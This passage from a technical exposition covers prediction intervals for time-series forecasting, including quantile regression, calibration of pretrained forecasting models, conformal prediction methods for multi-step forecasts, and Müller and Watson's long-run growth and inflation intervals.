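| Coverage of 50% intervals | 77.5% | 61.9% | 49.8% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 97.5% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Average width of 90% intervals (€/MWh) | 11.1 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

Here the single-model intervals were too wide, and quantile regression made them narrower. A team using the method also came second in the price section of a 2014 energy forecasting competition with 287 contestants. Statnett tried it with only two models and got an interval score of 242, better than every method in its table except the two that used quantile regression with trees. But Statnett warns that the weights can be unstable when the forecasts are highly correlated, as forecasts of the same quantity usually are.

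Kath and Ziel (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations*, describe quantile regression averaging as the status quo for energy markets. They also point out that when errors are roughly symmetric, estimating each end of a prediction interval separately does worse than assuming symmetry, because a symmetric method can use errors on both sides to estimate one width.

### Why fitted quantiles miss

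A fitted quantile is an estimate, and estimates in the tails are the least reliable. For n independent observations, the standard error of a sample quantile is approximately

$$\frac{1}{g(q_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}},$$

where g is the probability density of the outcomes. The density is low in the tails, which makes the error large. With 100 Gaussian observations and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.13 for the median, 0.27 for the 97.5th percentile and 0.37 for the 99th. A forecaster who correctly assumed a Gaussian shape could estimate the 97.5th percentile with a standard error of only 0.17, because every observation would help to determine it. Without that assumption, the estimate depends mainly on the few largest values.

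Coverage on the training data is also a poor guide to coverage on new data. Suppose a forecaster has ten years of monthly data with no trend, and fits a 90% interval with separate limits for each calendar month. Each month has ten observations, and the pinball loss is lowest when the interval runs from the smallest to the largest of them. All 120 training outcomes therefore fall inside. If conditions don't change, a new outcome is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh among the ten observations and itself, so it falls inside with probability 9/11, or 82%. A 95% or 99% interval fitted the same way would have the same limits.

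Since each quantile has its own equation, the fitted quantiles can also cross. If the 10th percentile is −2 + 1.1x and the 90th is 10 + 0.8x, the interval runs from 20 to 26 at x = 20. At x = 50, the 10th percentile is 53 and the 90th is 50, but a 10th percentile can't be higher than a 90th. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, often just outside the range of the data. Sorting the fitted values restores their order but doesn't make them accurate.

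Trends cause a more serious problem because they carry the series outside the range of the training data. Decision trees predict from groups of past outcomes, so if a series has risen from 100 to 150 and keeps rising to 175, trees fitted to its level will leave the 90th percentile near 150 and almost every outcome will be above it. Straight quantile lines would continue the trend, but also any trend in the width of the forecast interval, whether or not that made sense. Modelling changes or forecast errors instead of levels, as Taylor and Bunn did, avoids part of this problem.

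Minimising pinball loss does not guarantee coverage on new data. A conformal correction, which uses held-out data to widen or narrow the fitted interval, can add a guarantee under certain conditions.

### Neural and pretrained forecasters

Many neural networks now produce quantiles too. Pretrained forecasters are networks that developers train on large collections of series from many fields, so that users can apply them to a new series without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts them by how they represent uncertainty:

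- Lag-Llama and the first Moirai models predict the parameters of a distribution, such as Student's t or a mixture of several shapes.
- Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into 4,096 bins and predicts a probability for each.
- Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and TiRex predict a fixed set of quantiles directly and train on pinball loss.
- Sundial generates many possible future paths, and the user takes percentiles across them.

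Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained forecasters up to 64 steps ahead on six datasets. For each of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, they compared the stated probability with the share of outcomes that fell below the quantile, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was between 1 and 8 percentage points on five of the datasets, including hourly product reviews and daily crime reports. On the sixth, monthly US patent filings, it was 15 to 26 points, and all five models' intervals were too narrow. The patent data provide the study's closest thing to a long-range test, since 64 steps is more than five years, but the test years, 2004 to 2014, contain only two non-overlapping 64-month periods.

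The pretrained models were better calibrated than automatic ARIMA, whose intervals were usually much too wide. This is weak evidence, though, because the test may have calculated ARIMA's intervals badly. They were about twice as wide as the data required even on pure Gaussian noise, which ARIMA should handle perfectly.

Adler and colleagues also retrained the final layer of each network to produce different kinds of output. Quantiles, Student's t distributions and mixtures were about equally well calibrated, while Gaussian distributions were less well calibrated and consistently too wide. So when the network can learn the variance, a Gaussian shape doesn't always make intervals too narrow.

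A network's intervals can have the same fault as noise-only intervals when it forecasts further ahead than it can predict in one run. Some networks predict only 64 or 128 steps per run, and for longer forecasts they add their own median or mean forecast to the data and run again. The second run treats those values as real observations, so its intervals leave out their uncertainty. Suppose a network gives perfect 80% intervals for a random walk up to 64 steps ahead and then feeds back its median. At step 65, its interval would be as narrow as at step 1 and would cover only 13% of outcomes. At step 128, it would cover 64%.

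Feeding back random draws instead, as in path simulation, carries the uncertainty forward. Adler and colleagues tested forecasts 256 steps ahead and found that this was better calibrated than feeding back a separate forecast for each quantile, but both methods produced intervals that were too narrow. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast that far without feeding back their own output, tended to be better calibrated.

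Averaging over all horizons can make these forecasts look better than they are. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another pretrained forecaster, reports coverage within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at each of eleven quantiles, but this figure is pooled across horizons. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested 14 models on 55 datasets and also calculated the calibration error separately for each step. For 21 of the datasets, it compared three forecast lengths. The errors are in percentage points and can be in either direction.

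| Average forecast length (steps) | Error after pooling all steps | Average error at each step | Error at the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| 491 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| 737 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

The average error at each step roughly doubles between the shortest and longest forecasts. The last column would grow somewhat even if the average error didn't, because a longer forecast has more steps to pick the worst from. For hourly data, 737 steps is only about a month.

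Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had an error of 0.8 points when all hours were pooled, but the error reached 38 points at some times of day. The quantiles were too high at some hours and too low at others, so the errors cancelled in the pooled figure. Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile.

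Some models were badly calibrated even on average. In the same evaluation, Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The researchers used the earliest fifth of the data to relabel the quantiles according to their past coverage, which cut the pooled error on the remaining data by 37% on average across the models. The error fell by 67% when they chose the correction data at random from the whole period, but a real forecaster can't use data from the future. The correction applied one adjustment to every horizon, so it couldn't fix quantiles that were too high at some steps and too low at others.

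## What does conformal prediction guarantee for a time series?

Conformal prediction builds intervals from past forecast errors, as older methods do, but it adds a small adjustment for the number of errors and comes with a proof of coverage. The proof holds for any model and any number of errors if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Time series are rarely exchangeable, so the intervals' coverage depends on how far the series departs from that condition.

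### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Forecast the n values in the calibration set and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a nominal level of 1 − α, calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Forecast the new value and extend the interval on each side by the kth smallest error.

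With 19 calibration errors and a 90% interval, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 14 and the new forecast is 200, the interval runs from 186 to 214.

This works because the new forecast's absolute error, when ranked with the 19 old ones, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 if the 20 errors are exchangeable and there are no ties. It is no larger than the 18th smallest old error exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the model or the shape of the error distribution, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one. But the training and calibration sets must be separate, because errors on the data used for fitting tend to be smaller than errors on new data.

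Using n + 1 instead of n matters in small samples. For a 90% interval with 10 calibration errors, the 9th smallest error would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%, so the rule uses the 10th, which gives 91%. With eight errors, the rule requires the 9th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

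The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a forecaster might have had. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of an interval based on 19 errors has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across sets, and about 8% of sets give coverage below 80%. With 199 errors, the standard deviation falls to 2.1 points.

### Correcting fitted quantiles

The proof needs only the ranks of the errors, so it also works for other measures of how badly an outcome fits a forecast. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, call such a measure a score and note that split conformal prediction can use any score function. In 2019 Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced conformalized quantile regression, which applies the same steps to fitted quantiles. For an interval from q_low(x) to q_high(x), the score of an outcome y is

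$$\max\{\,q_{\text{low}}(x)-y,\;\;y-q_{\text{high}}(x)\,\}.$$

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside. The forecaster calculates the scores on the calibration set, takes the kth smallest and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if that score is negative.

In an earlier example, fitted quantile lines gave 80% intervals of 45 to 70 and 180 to 280. With 19 calibration cases, k is 16. If the 16th smallest score is 6, the intervals widen to 39 to 76 and 174 to 286. If it is −3, they shrink to 48 to 67 and 183 to 277.

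The correction moves the ends of every interval by the same number of units. If the intervals are too narrow in winter, it can restore average coverage only by widening the summer ones too. The correction is also small when the fitted quantiles are already accurate, as they were in Statnett's power-trading data.

### Coverage in each situation

The 90% coverage of a conformal interval is an average over all situations. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, simulated errors whose standard deviation depends on two conditions, rising from 0.5 when either is at its lowest to 3.5 when both are at their highest. They tested each method's one-step 90% intervals on 1,000 outcomes and repeated this 100 times. The methods included adaptive conformal inference, which changes the level after every hit or miss, and their own TRACK, which gives more weight to calibration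 errors from similar conditions.

| Conditions | Split conformal | Adaptive | TRACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 99.5% | 99.5% | 89.9% |
| Only the first high | 94.6% | 94.6% | 90.0% |
| Only the second high | 94.7% | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Both high | 70.6% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| All outcomes | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Average width | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

All three methods would pass a test of average coverage. But when both conditions were high, outcomes would fall outside the first two methods' intervals nearly three times as often as a forecaster expected. Coverage also varied for hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, where split conformal intervals covered 90% overall, but 81% in one of four sets of conditions and at least 98% in the others. TRACK's coverage ranged from 88% to 94%.

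TRACK needs enough similar cases in the calibration data. In a harder simulation with changing volatility, it covered 79% of outcomes when the predictor was low and 84% when it was high. Split conformal covered 73% and 55%, respectively. TRACK's theory also assumes that the series is stationary.

No method can guarantee the right coverage in every situation without assumptions about the data. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) cites a proof that intervals with such a guarantee must have infinite average length when the predictors vary continuously, even if the observations are independent.

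The guarantee also does not limit how wide the intervals can be. A model that issued random numbers as forecasts would have the same coverage as a good model, because its large calibration errors would make its intervals very wide.

### Why a time series is not exchangeable

Order matters in most time series. Shuffling the values of a random walk, for example, would destroy its pattern of small steps. But the proof only requires the scores to be exchangeable, and that depends on the model as well as the series. The naïve method's one-step errors on a random walk are the walk's independent steps, so the guarantee holds exactly. Its ten-step errors are not exchangeable, because nearby errors share some of the same steps and are therefore correlated.

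The coverage guarantee can fail completely when a model misses a trend. Suppose the model's absolute errors grow by one unit each period. If the 19 calibration errors run from 1 to 19, a 90% interval has a half-width of 18. The next error is 20, so the outcome falls outside the interval. The interval will miss every time even if the forecaster adds each new error and drops the oldest. The proof requires the newest error to be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, but here it always has rank 20.

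Clustered errors cause a milder problem. After several large errors, the next is likely to be large too, even if the series has no trend. Barber and Pananjady point out that using recent observations as predictors can make a model's errors dependent on one another even when the observations are exchangeable.

### How much coverage dependence costs

Split conformal intervals still often have nearly the right coverage on real time series, and Barber and Pananjady set out to explain why. In their simulation, the forecaster knows the true relationship between the predictor and the outcome, so the errors are pure noise. Each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent Gaussian draws, so two errors share draws only if they are at most t periods apart.

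When t is zero, the 90% intervals have exactly 90% coverage. When t is larger, coverage falls short, and the shortfall looked roughly proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration errors. Barber and Pananjady averaged a million trials for each point they plotted, so the pattern isn't due to chance. Forecasts several steps ahead produce errors with t above zero. For example, a ten-step error for a random walk with known drift is the sum of ten shocks, so t is 9.

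They then proved a general limit on the loss. For a stationary series and a model that was trained on separate data and doesn't use recent values,

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

β(τ) measures how strongly two stretches of the series still depend on each other when τ observations separate them. It is zero if they are independent. The first term arises because deleting τ errors from the list can move the new error's rank by at most τ places. A larger gap τ leaves less dependence but costs more places, and the bound uses the best compromise.

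In the simulation, β(t) is zero, so the loss is at most t/(n + 1). With t = 5, that is 5 percentage points for 100 calibration errors and 0.5 points for 1,000. The bound is larger when dependence fades gradually. If the errors follow an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, a formula for β(τ) in He and Yang's paper gives a bound of about 20 points with 100 calibration errors and 3 points with 1,000.

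These are upper limits, and the actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. But the bound can't be improved much in general. Barber and Pananjady construct series for which the coverage of 90% intervals falls by at least 22.5% of the amount the bound allows. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues was much looser because it shrank in proportion to √(τ/n) instead of τ/n. For τ = 5 and n = 1,000, √(τ/n) is about 0.07 and τ/n is 0.005.

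If the forecaster trains the model on the earlier part of the same series, the first calibration errors immediately follow the training data and may be unusually small. The bound then requires a second gap, between training and calibration. All these results are most useful when dependence is short-lived and the series is long and stable. They do not protect against the missed trend or a change in the process after the forecast origin.

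### Adjusting the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't assume that the series is stable. It starts with an ordinary conformal interval but changes the level as outcomes arrive. In the form that Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, sets out, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

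Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the miss rate used to make the current interval, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The step size γ determines how fast the level changes. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.5 points. A short run might go like this:

| Forecast | Miss rate used | Nominal level of the interval | Result | Next miss rate |
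|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | Miss | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 94.5% | Hit | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 94.0% | Hit | 6.5% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 93.5% | Miss | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98.0% | Miss | −2.5% |
| 6 | −2.5% | Infinite interval | Hit | −2.0% |

A miss rate of zero or below requires an infinite interval, which can't miss. In this run, the intervals would stay infinite from the sixth forecast to the eleventh.

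Nine hits exactly undo one miss, so the level can settle only if about one forecast in ten misses. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, turn this into a two-line proof. Adding up the rule over T forecasts gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The miss rate α_t can't drift far below 0 or above 1, because below 0 the interval is infinite and always contains the outcome, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof makes no assumption about the series, so the result holds even if an opponent chooses the series to make the intervals fail.

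The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If α_1 is 10%, the average miss rate after T forecasts is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of the target, where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, a common choice, this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts. With γ = 0.05 it is 1.9 points, but the larger step makes the intervals less stable and more often infinite.

The result also guarantees only a long-run frequency, not the probability that the next interval will contain its outcome. For example, nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one would meet a 90% coverage target.

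Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, show that intervals with correct coverage can still be wider than necessary. They fitted a regression to 500 observations and didn't refit it when the series later jumped by 5, so the forecasts were then about 4 too low on average. Adaptive intervals still covered 90% of outcomes, but only by widening on both sides, to an average width of 8.7. Moving the centre up by the true bias would have allowed a width of 3.4, and correcting with a running estimate of the bias reduced the width to 5.5. On three real series with no known jump, however, the same correction made the interval score 6% to 15% worse. Correcting the EIA's energy forecasts for past bias carries the same risk, because that bias often reversed.

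### Several steps ahead

Errors at different horizons differ in size, so Wang and Hyndman calibrate each horizon separately. They also calibrate the upper and lower ends separately, aiming for a 5% miss rate at each end of a 90% interval.

Delay is the harder problem, because a forecaster learns whether a 12-month forecast made in January was right only the following January, after making 11 more at that horizon. If the series changes in the meantime, those 11 intervals can't reflect the change. The update at time t therefore has to use the result of the forecast made h periods earlier.

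Wang and Hyndman's method, autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP), sets the distance from the forecast to one end of the interval as

$$q_{t+h|t}=\underbrace{q^{P}_{t+h|t}}_{\text{latest result}}+\underbrace{r_t\Big(\sum_{i=h+1}^{t}(\text{err}_{i|i-h}-\alpha)\Big)}_{\text{all past results}}+\underbrace{\tilde s_{t+h|t}}_{\text{predicted error}}.$$

In this formula, α is the target miss rate for that end.

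- The first term rises a little after a miss and falls a little after a hit, like the adaptive rule but in the units of the data.
- The second term depends on the running excess of misses over the target. The function r_t becomes very large when that excess does, which forces the interval to widen.
- The third term predicts the coming forecast error from earlier ones.

The third term uses the correlation between forecast errors several steps ahead. In an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, the two-step error is 0.8 times the one-step error from the same origin plus a new shock. AcMCP averages two predictions of the error, one based on past errors at the same horizon and the other on predicted errors at shorter horizons, since the real ones are still unknown. If the point forecasts were the best possible, nothing known at the forecast origin would predict whether they would turn out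 too high or too low, so this term can help only to the extent that the forecasts can be improved. Wang and Hyndman's simulation of an autoregression fits this reasoning, since the forecasting model had the right form and the intervals with and without the term mostly overlapped.

Coverage doesn't depend on how good the error predictions are. Wang and Hyndman prove that over n forecasts at horizon h, average coverage is at least

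$$1-\alpha-2\,\frac{c\,g(n)+h}{n},$$

where α is now the total miss rate. The constant c and the function g describe how strongly the method reacts to accumulated misses, and g(n) grows more slowly than n. The delay contributes 2h/n to the possible shortfall. For 120 monthly forecasts, that is 1.7 percentage points one month ahead and 20 points 12 months ahead. The shortfall vanishes in the long run at any fixed horizon, whatever the series does, but the proof doesn't guarantee coverage over any particular year or two.

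One test of AcMCP used forecasts of monthly spending on eating out in the Australian state of Victoria, with 20 years of data for training and five for calibration. It compared AcMCP with adaptive conformal inference, whose step size was tuned on the test data, giving the adaptive method an advantage. The target coverage was 90%, and interval widths are in millions of dollars.

| Months ahead | Coverage, AcMCP | Coverage, adaptive | Median width, AcMCP | Median width, adaptive |
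|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 92% | 63 | 65 |
| 4 | 89% | 92% | 111 | 121 |
| 7 | 87% | 89% | 198 | 141 |
| 9 | 90% | 86% | 169 | 162 |
| 12 | 92% | 86% | 297 | 182 |

AcMCP kept its coverage at 12 months, but its intervals were more than 60% wider. At seven months it was worse on both coverage and width. The test had only 153 forecasts one month ahead and fewer at longer horizons, so differences of two or three points mean little. Tuning the adaptive method also produced many infinite intervals across all four of Wang and Hyndman's datasets. Wang and Hyndman had to cap at least one end in 12% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and horizon.

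In a test on daily electricity demand up to seven days ahead, several simpler conformal methods produced intervals that contained too few outcomes in many periods after September 2014. AcMCP largely avoided this by making wider intervals. Wang and Hyndman still warn grid planners not to set reserves from average coverage alone, because the outcomes outside the intervals may fall on the days of highest demand.

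Conformal prediction still works when a model's inputs must themselves be forecast, as long as the calibration errors come from forecasts that also used predicted inputs. In a simulation with one uncertain input, coverage stayed at 90% whether the model used the input's actual future values or predictions of them. Using predictions widened the three-step-ahead intervals by 8% when the input was fairly steady and by 97% when it was volatile.

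Hallberg Szabadváry suggests accepting a higher miss rate at longer horizons. For electricity demand five hours ahead, raising the target miss rate from 10% to 30% cut the average interval width from 1.71 to 1.01, and 29.5% of outcomes fell outside the intervals. As with Granger's 50% intervals, users get a narrower range and are told how often to expect a miss.

### Eight methods on monthly sales

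The benchmark in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* gives a broader comparison. It used more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries, with automatic ARIMA forecasts up to 12 months ahead and a 90% target. Five of the eight methods reached the target:

- split conformal prediction with a separate list of errors for each horizon
- the ordinary Gaussian formula from the ARIMA model
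- adaptive conformal inference
- AcMCP
- a method that calibrates on the errors of other series and aims to cover all 12 months at once.

Three methods had less than nominal coverage. One was a software package's built-in conformal option, which collects errors from several past forecast dates. Another used errors from an ensemble of models, each tested on data left out of its own fit. The third, sequential predictive conformal inference, predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors, and it had the lowest coverage of all. Its coverage was also low in tests on real data by He and Yang, where its nominal 90% intervals covered 75% of outcomes for wind power and 74% for bicycle rentals.

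The first three methods in the list had the best interval scores, but were too close to rank in an initial test. With more series, split conformal came first, the Gaussian formula second and adaptive conformal inference third. Split conformal is close to the procedure that Williams and Goodman published in 1971. AcMCP scored significantly worse than these three, probably in part because monthly series give it few results to learn from. Every method ran with its default settings, so tuning might have changed the order. The benchmark also averages coverage over all 12 months, which could hide a shortfall at the longer horizons.

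### Whole paths

The simplest way to keep a whole 12-month path inside its intervals is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed miss rate among the horizons. If the chance of any miss in 12 months is to be at most 10%, each interval is allowed a miss rate of 0.83% and needs at least 119 calibration errors to be finite. One series rarely has that many. The benchmark's fifth method takes calibration errors from other series, which requires whole series to be exchangeable with one another. Exchangeability is more plausible for similar shops than for successive months, although a recession that hits every shop would make it less so.

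He and Yang instead combine the errors along a path into one score,

$$\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{e_j^2}{S_j},$$

where e_j is the error j steps ahead and S_j is the recent average squared error at that horizon. Dividing by S_j stops the later, larger errors from dominating. They then calibrate this score in the usual way, with more weight on similar conditions. For wind power over the next ten hours, their 90% regions contained 90.4% of paths, against 97.8% for a Bonferroni method, and were about 13% smaller on a per-hour scale. For bicycle rentals they were only 2% smaller.

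However, a limit on an average allows one very large error if the others are small. With ten independent Gaussian hourly errors of known standard deviation, a 90% region would include a path that matched the forecast exactly for nine hours and differed from it by almost four standard deviations in the tenth. A grid operator who must avoid a shortage in every hour would need a separate limit for each hour.

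Li and colleagues argue that covering the whole path is unnecessarily strict for uses such as epidemic forecasting, where users look at each week separately. Their method keeps the long-run coverage at each horizon but slightly adjusts the adaptive levels to make the intervals narrower or smoother across horizons. If the adaptive rule gives a miss rate of 10%, for example, the method might use anything from 5% to 15%.

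### Calibrating without giving up training data

Split conformal prediction reserves part of the data for calibration, which leaves less for fitting the model and is a problem when the record is short. The jackknife avoids this by leaving out one observation at a time, refitting the model to the rest and recording the error on the one left out. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly on a time series. When the model predicts period k, its training data include period k + 1, which shares some of the same shocks. A real forecast can't use data from later periods, so the recorded errors are too small.

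Their remedy is to leave out the next few periods as well. They tested it on 200 simulated observations in which each value shares one shock with the next. The ordinary jackknife's 90% regions covered far too few outcomes when the forecast was for many variables at once. Leaving out a window brought coverage close to that of split conformal prediction. It also gave smaller regions than split conformal prediction, because the final model could use all 200 observations instead of half. The method has to fit the model once for every observation, and its guarantee holds only if removing a few observations barely changes the forecasts. The forecaster also has to choose a window at least as long as the dependence in the series.

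## Which methods hold up over several years?

Methods that estimate an interval's width from past errors run short of data when the horizon is several years. Suppose a forecaster has 60 yearly observations and fits a model to a moving 30-year window. The first ten-year forecast starts in year 30, and the last one that can be checked starts in year 50. That gives 21 errors, but the forecast periods overlap, and the 30 years they cover contain only three separate decades.

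| Years ahead | Past errors | Non-overlapping periods | Equivalent independent errors | Finite conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90% and 95% |
| 5 | 26 | 6 | 8 | 90% and 95% |
| 10 | 21 | 3 | 3.6 | 90% and 95% |
| 20 | 11 | 1 | 1.5 | 90% only |
| 25 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | Neither |

The fourth column is for a random walk with known drift. It gives the number of independent errors that would measure the error variance equally well. Two forecasts made k years apart share h − k shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − k/h. For Gaussian errors, the squares of these correlations determine how much n overlapping errors are worth:

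$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{n+2\sum_{k=1}^{m}(n-k)\left(1-\frac{k}{h}\right)^2},$$

where m is the smaller of h − 1 and n − 1.

The last column applies split conformal prediction's minimum of 9 scores for 90% and 19 for 95%, which takes no account of overlap.

### What 21 overlapping errors can support

For the same random walk, the shortage of separate decades affects each method differently.

- **Gaussian interval from past errors.** With a variance estimate worth 3.6 independent errors, a nominal 95% interval covers about 87% of outcomes. Full coverage would take a multiplier of about 2.9 instead of 1.96.
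- **Quantile regression.** With no predictors, the fitted 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the smallest and largest of the 21 errors. Twenty-one independent errors would give 91% coverage and three would give 50%, so the true figure lies in between. Adding predictors leaves even less data for each coefficient.
- **Split conformal prediction.** The 95% interval extends on each side by the largest absolute error. By the same reasoning, its coverage is between 75% and 95%.
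- **Adaptive updating.** For a forecaster who starts today, the first correction comes ten years late. Replaying the past record supplies 21 results at once. But with a step size of 0.05 and a 10% target, the guarantee then allows the average miss rate to be 90 percentage points above target, which rules out nothing.

Waiting for more data is not practical, because nineteen separate decades after a 30-year window would take 220 years of observations. The forecaster has to add information another way, either by assuming more about how the series behaves over long periods or by borrowing errors from other series.

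### A long-run forecast from thirteen numbers

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, use the first approach. They forecast the average growth rate over the next h years. This also gives a forecast of the final level, because the log of the final level equals the log of today's level plus h times the average growth rate.

They reduce the whole history to its mean and a few slow-moving summaries. Each summary is a weighted average of the data, with weights that follow a cosine wave:

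$$X_j=\frac{\sqrt2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\left(\frac{j\pi(t-\tfrac12)}{T}\right)x_t,\qquad j=1,\dots,q.$$

Wave j takes 2T/j years to complete a cycle. With 68 years of data and q = 12, the cycles range from 136 years down to about 11. Müller and Watson discard faster movements because quarterly ups and downs are usually little help in predicting the next quarter-century, and fitting them can distort a model's long-run forecasts. The summaries are averages of many observations, so they are roughly Gaussian even if the data are not.

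If growth varies around a constant mean and its shocks soon fade, the interval is

$$\bar x\pm t_q\,s_{LR}\sqrt{\frac1T+\frac1h},\qquad s_{LR}^2=\frac Tq\sum_{j=1}^{q}X_j^2.$$

As in the random walk with drift, one term under the root comes from future shocks (1/h) and the other from error in the estimated mean (1/T). The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with q = 12 degrees of freedom, because only 12 numbers determine s_LR. For a 90% interval, it is 1.78 instead of the normal distribution's 1.645.

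Growth may be more persistent than this, but the data contain little information about how persistent it is. Müller and Watson therefore allow for a range of persistence, using a parameter d that runs from −0.4 to 1. Shocks to the growth rate fade quickly at d = 0, fade slowly when d is between 0 and 1, and last forever at d = 1. When d is negative, slow growth tends to be followed by fast growth, which brings the level back towards its trend. For US GDP per head, any value from −0.4 to 0.2 fits reasonably well, while for inflation the best fit is about 0.65.

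Their Bayesian interval gives every value of d the same prior probability. It covers 90% of outcomes on average across those values, but only 81% for the least favourable one when the horizon is half the length of the data. Müller and Watson then add two more parameters, b and c, and describe the strength of cycles at each low frequency ω by

$$S(\omega)\propto\left(\frac{1}{\omega^2+c^2}\right)^{d}+b^2.$$

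This includes the wandering drift from the earlier example, which is nearly the hardest case to cover because ordinary noise hides it. They widen the Bayesian interval until it covers at least 90% of outcomes for every allowed combination of b, c and d, while adding as little as possible to its average length.

The table shows their 90% intervals for average yearly US growth and inflation over 2014 to 2039, based on data from 1947 to 2014.

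| Method | GDP per head | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, shocks fade | 0.9% to 3.0% | 1.4% to 5.7% |
| Bayesian, uncertain d | 0.7% to 3.0% | −1.8% to 6.5% |
| Widened to cover every case | −0.3% to 3.0% | −2.6% to 6.8% |

Over 25 years, the widened interval for GDP per head runs from a fall of about 7% to slightly more than a doubling. Only the lower end moved, because the slow growth at the end of the sample might persist. For inflation, allowing for persistence more than doubles the interval's width. Müller and Watson defend including an average as low as −2.6% by pointing out that Japan's ten-year average inflation was below zero from 2003 to 2013.

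Müller and Watson also compared their results with a 75-year growth forecast by the US Congressional Budget Office, which had simulated its model with fixed parameter values. The office's 80% interval was nearly the same as their Bayesian one, 1.3% to 2.5%. They attribute this to two errors that cancelled. Fixing the parameters made the office's interval too narrow, and ignoring GDP's tendency to return to trend made it too wide.

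The forecaster must still choose how many summaries to use, and the choice affects the interval. Using 6 summaries instead of 12 moves the lower end of the widened GDP interval from −0.3% to −0.8%, and using 24 moves it to zero. Large changes in volatility are a bigger problem. The constant-mean formula, applied to data for 1901 to 1946, gives a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth over the next 46 years. Actual growth averaged 2.1%, but it was so much steadier after the war that an interval of 1.3% to 2.4% would have been wide enough. In simulations where volatility shifted at random, coverage of the widened 90% intervals fell as low as 79%.

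### A long horizon measured in days

No country has enough history to test these intervals on many separate 25-year periods. Müller and Watson therefore used daily financial data, forecasting the average over the next 130 trading days from the previous 260. This keeps the horizon at half the length of the sample and provides more than a hundred separate test periods.

Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019) used the same setup in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* to compare methods at horizons of 20 to 130 days, so "long-term" in their tests means about six months at most.

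A method by Zhou and colleagues is similar to building an interval from past errors. It averages every run of 130 consecutive days in the sample and takes percentiles of those averages. But 260 days contain only two runs that don't overlap. In the easiest simulations, nominal 90% intervals covered 85% of outcomes at 20 days and 48% at 130 days. Chudý and colleagues raised coverage at 130 days to 78% by resampling blocks of the history and smoothing the percentiles. When shocks faded slowly and extreme values were common, the same changes raised coverage only from 34% to 54%.

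On real data, they compared this adjusted method with Müller and Watson's widened intervals and with simulated paths that used resampled residuals but kept the fitted parameters fixed. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for the 130-day average.

| Series | Müller and Watson, widened | Adjusted past averages | Simulated paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock returns | 96% | 82% | 63% |
| Squared stock returns | 86% | 87% | 52% |
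| Three-month interest rate | 72% | 76% | 46% |

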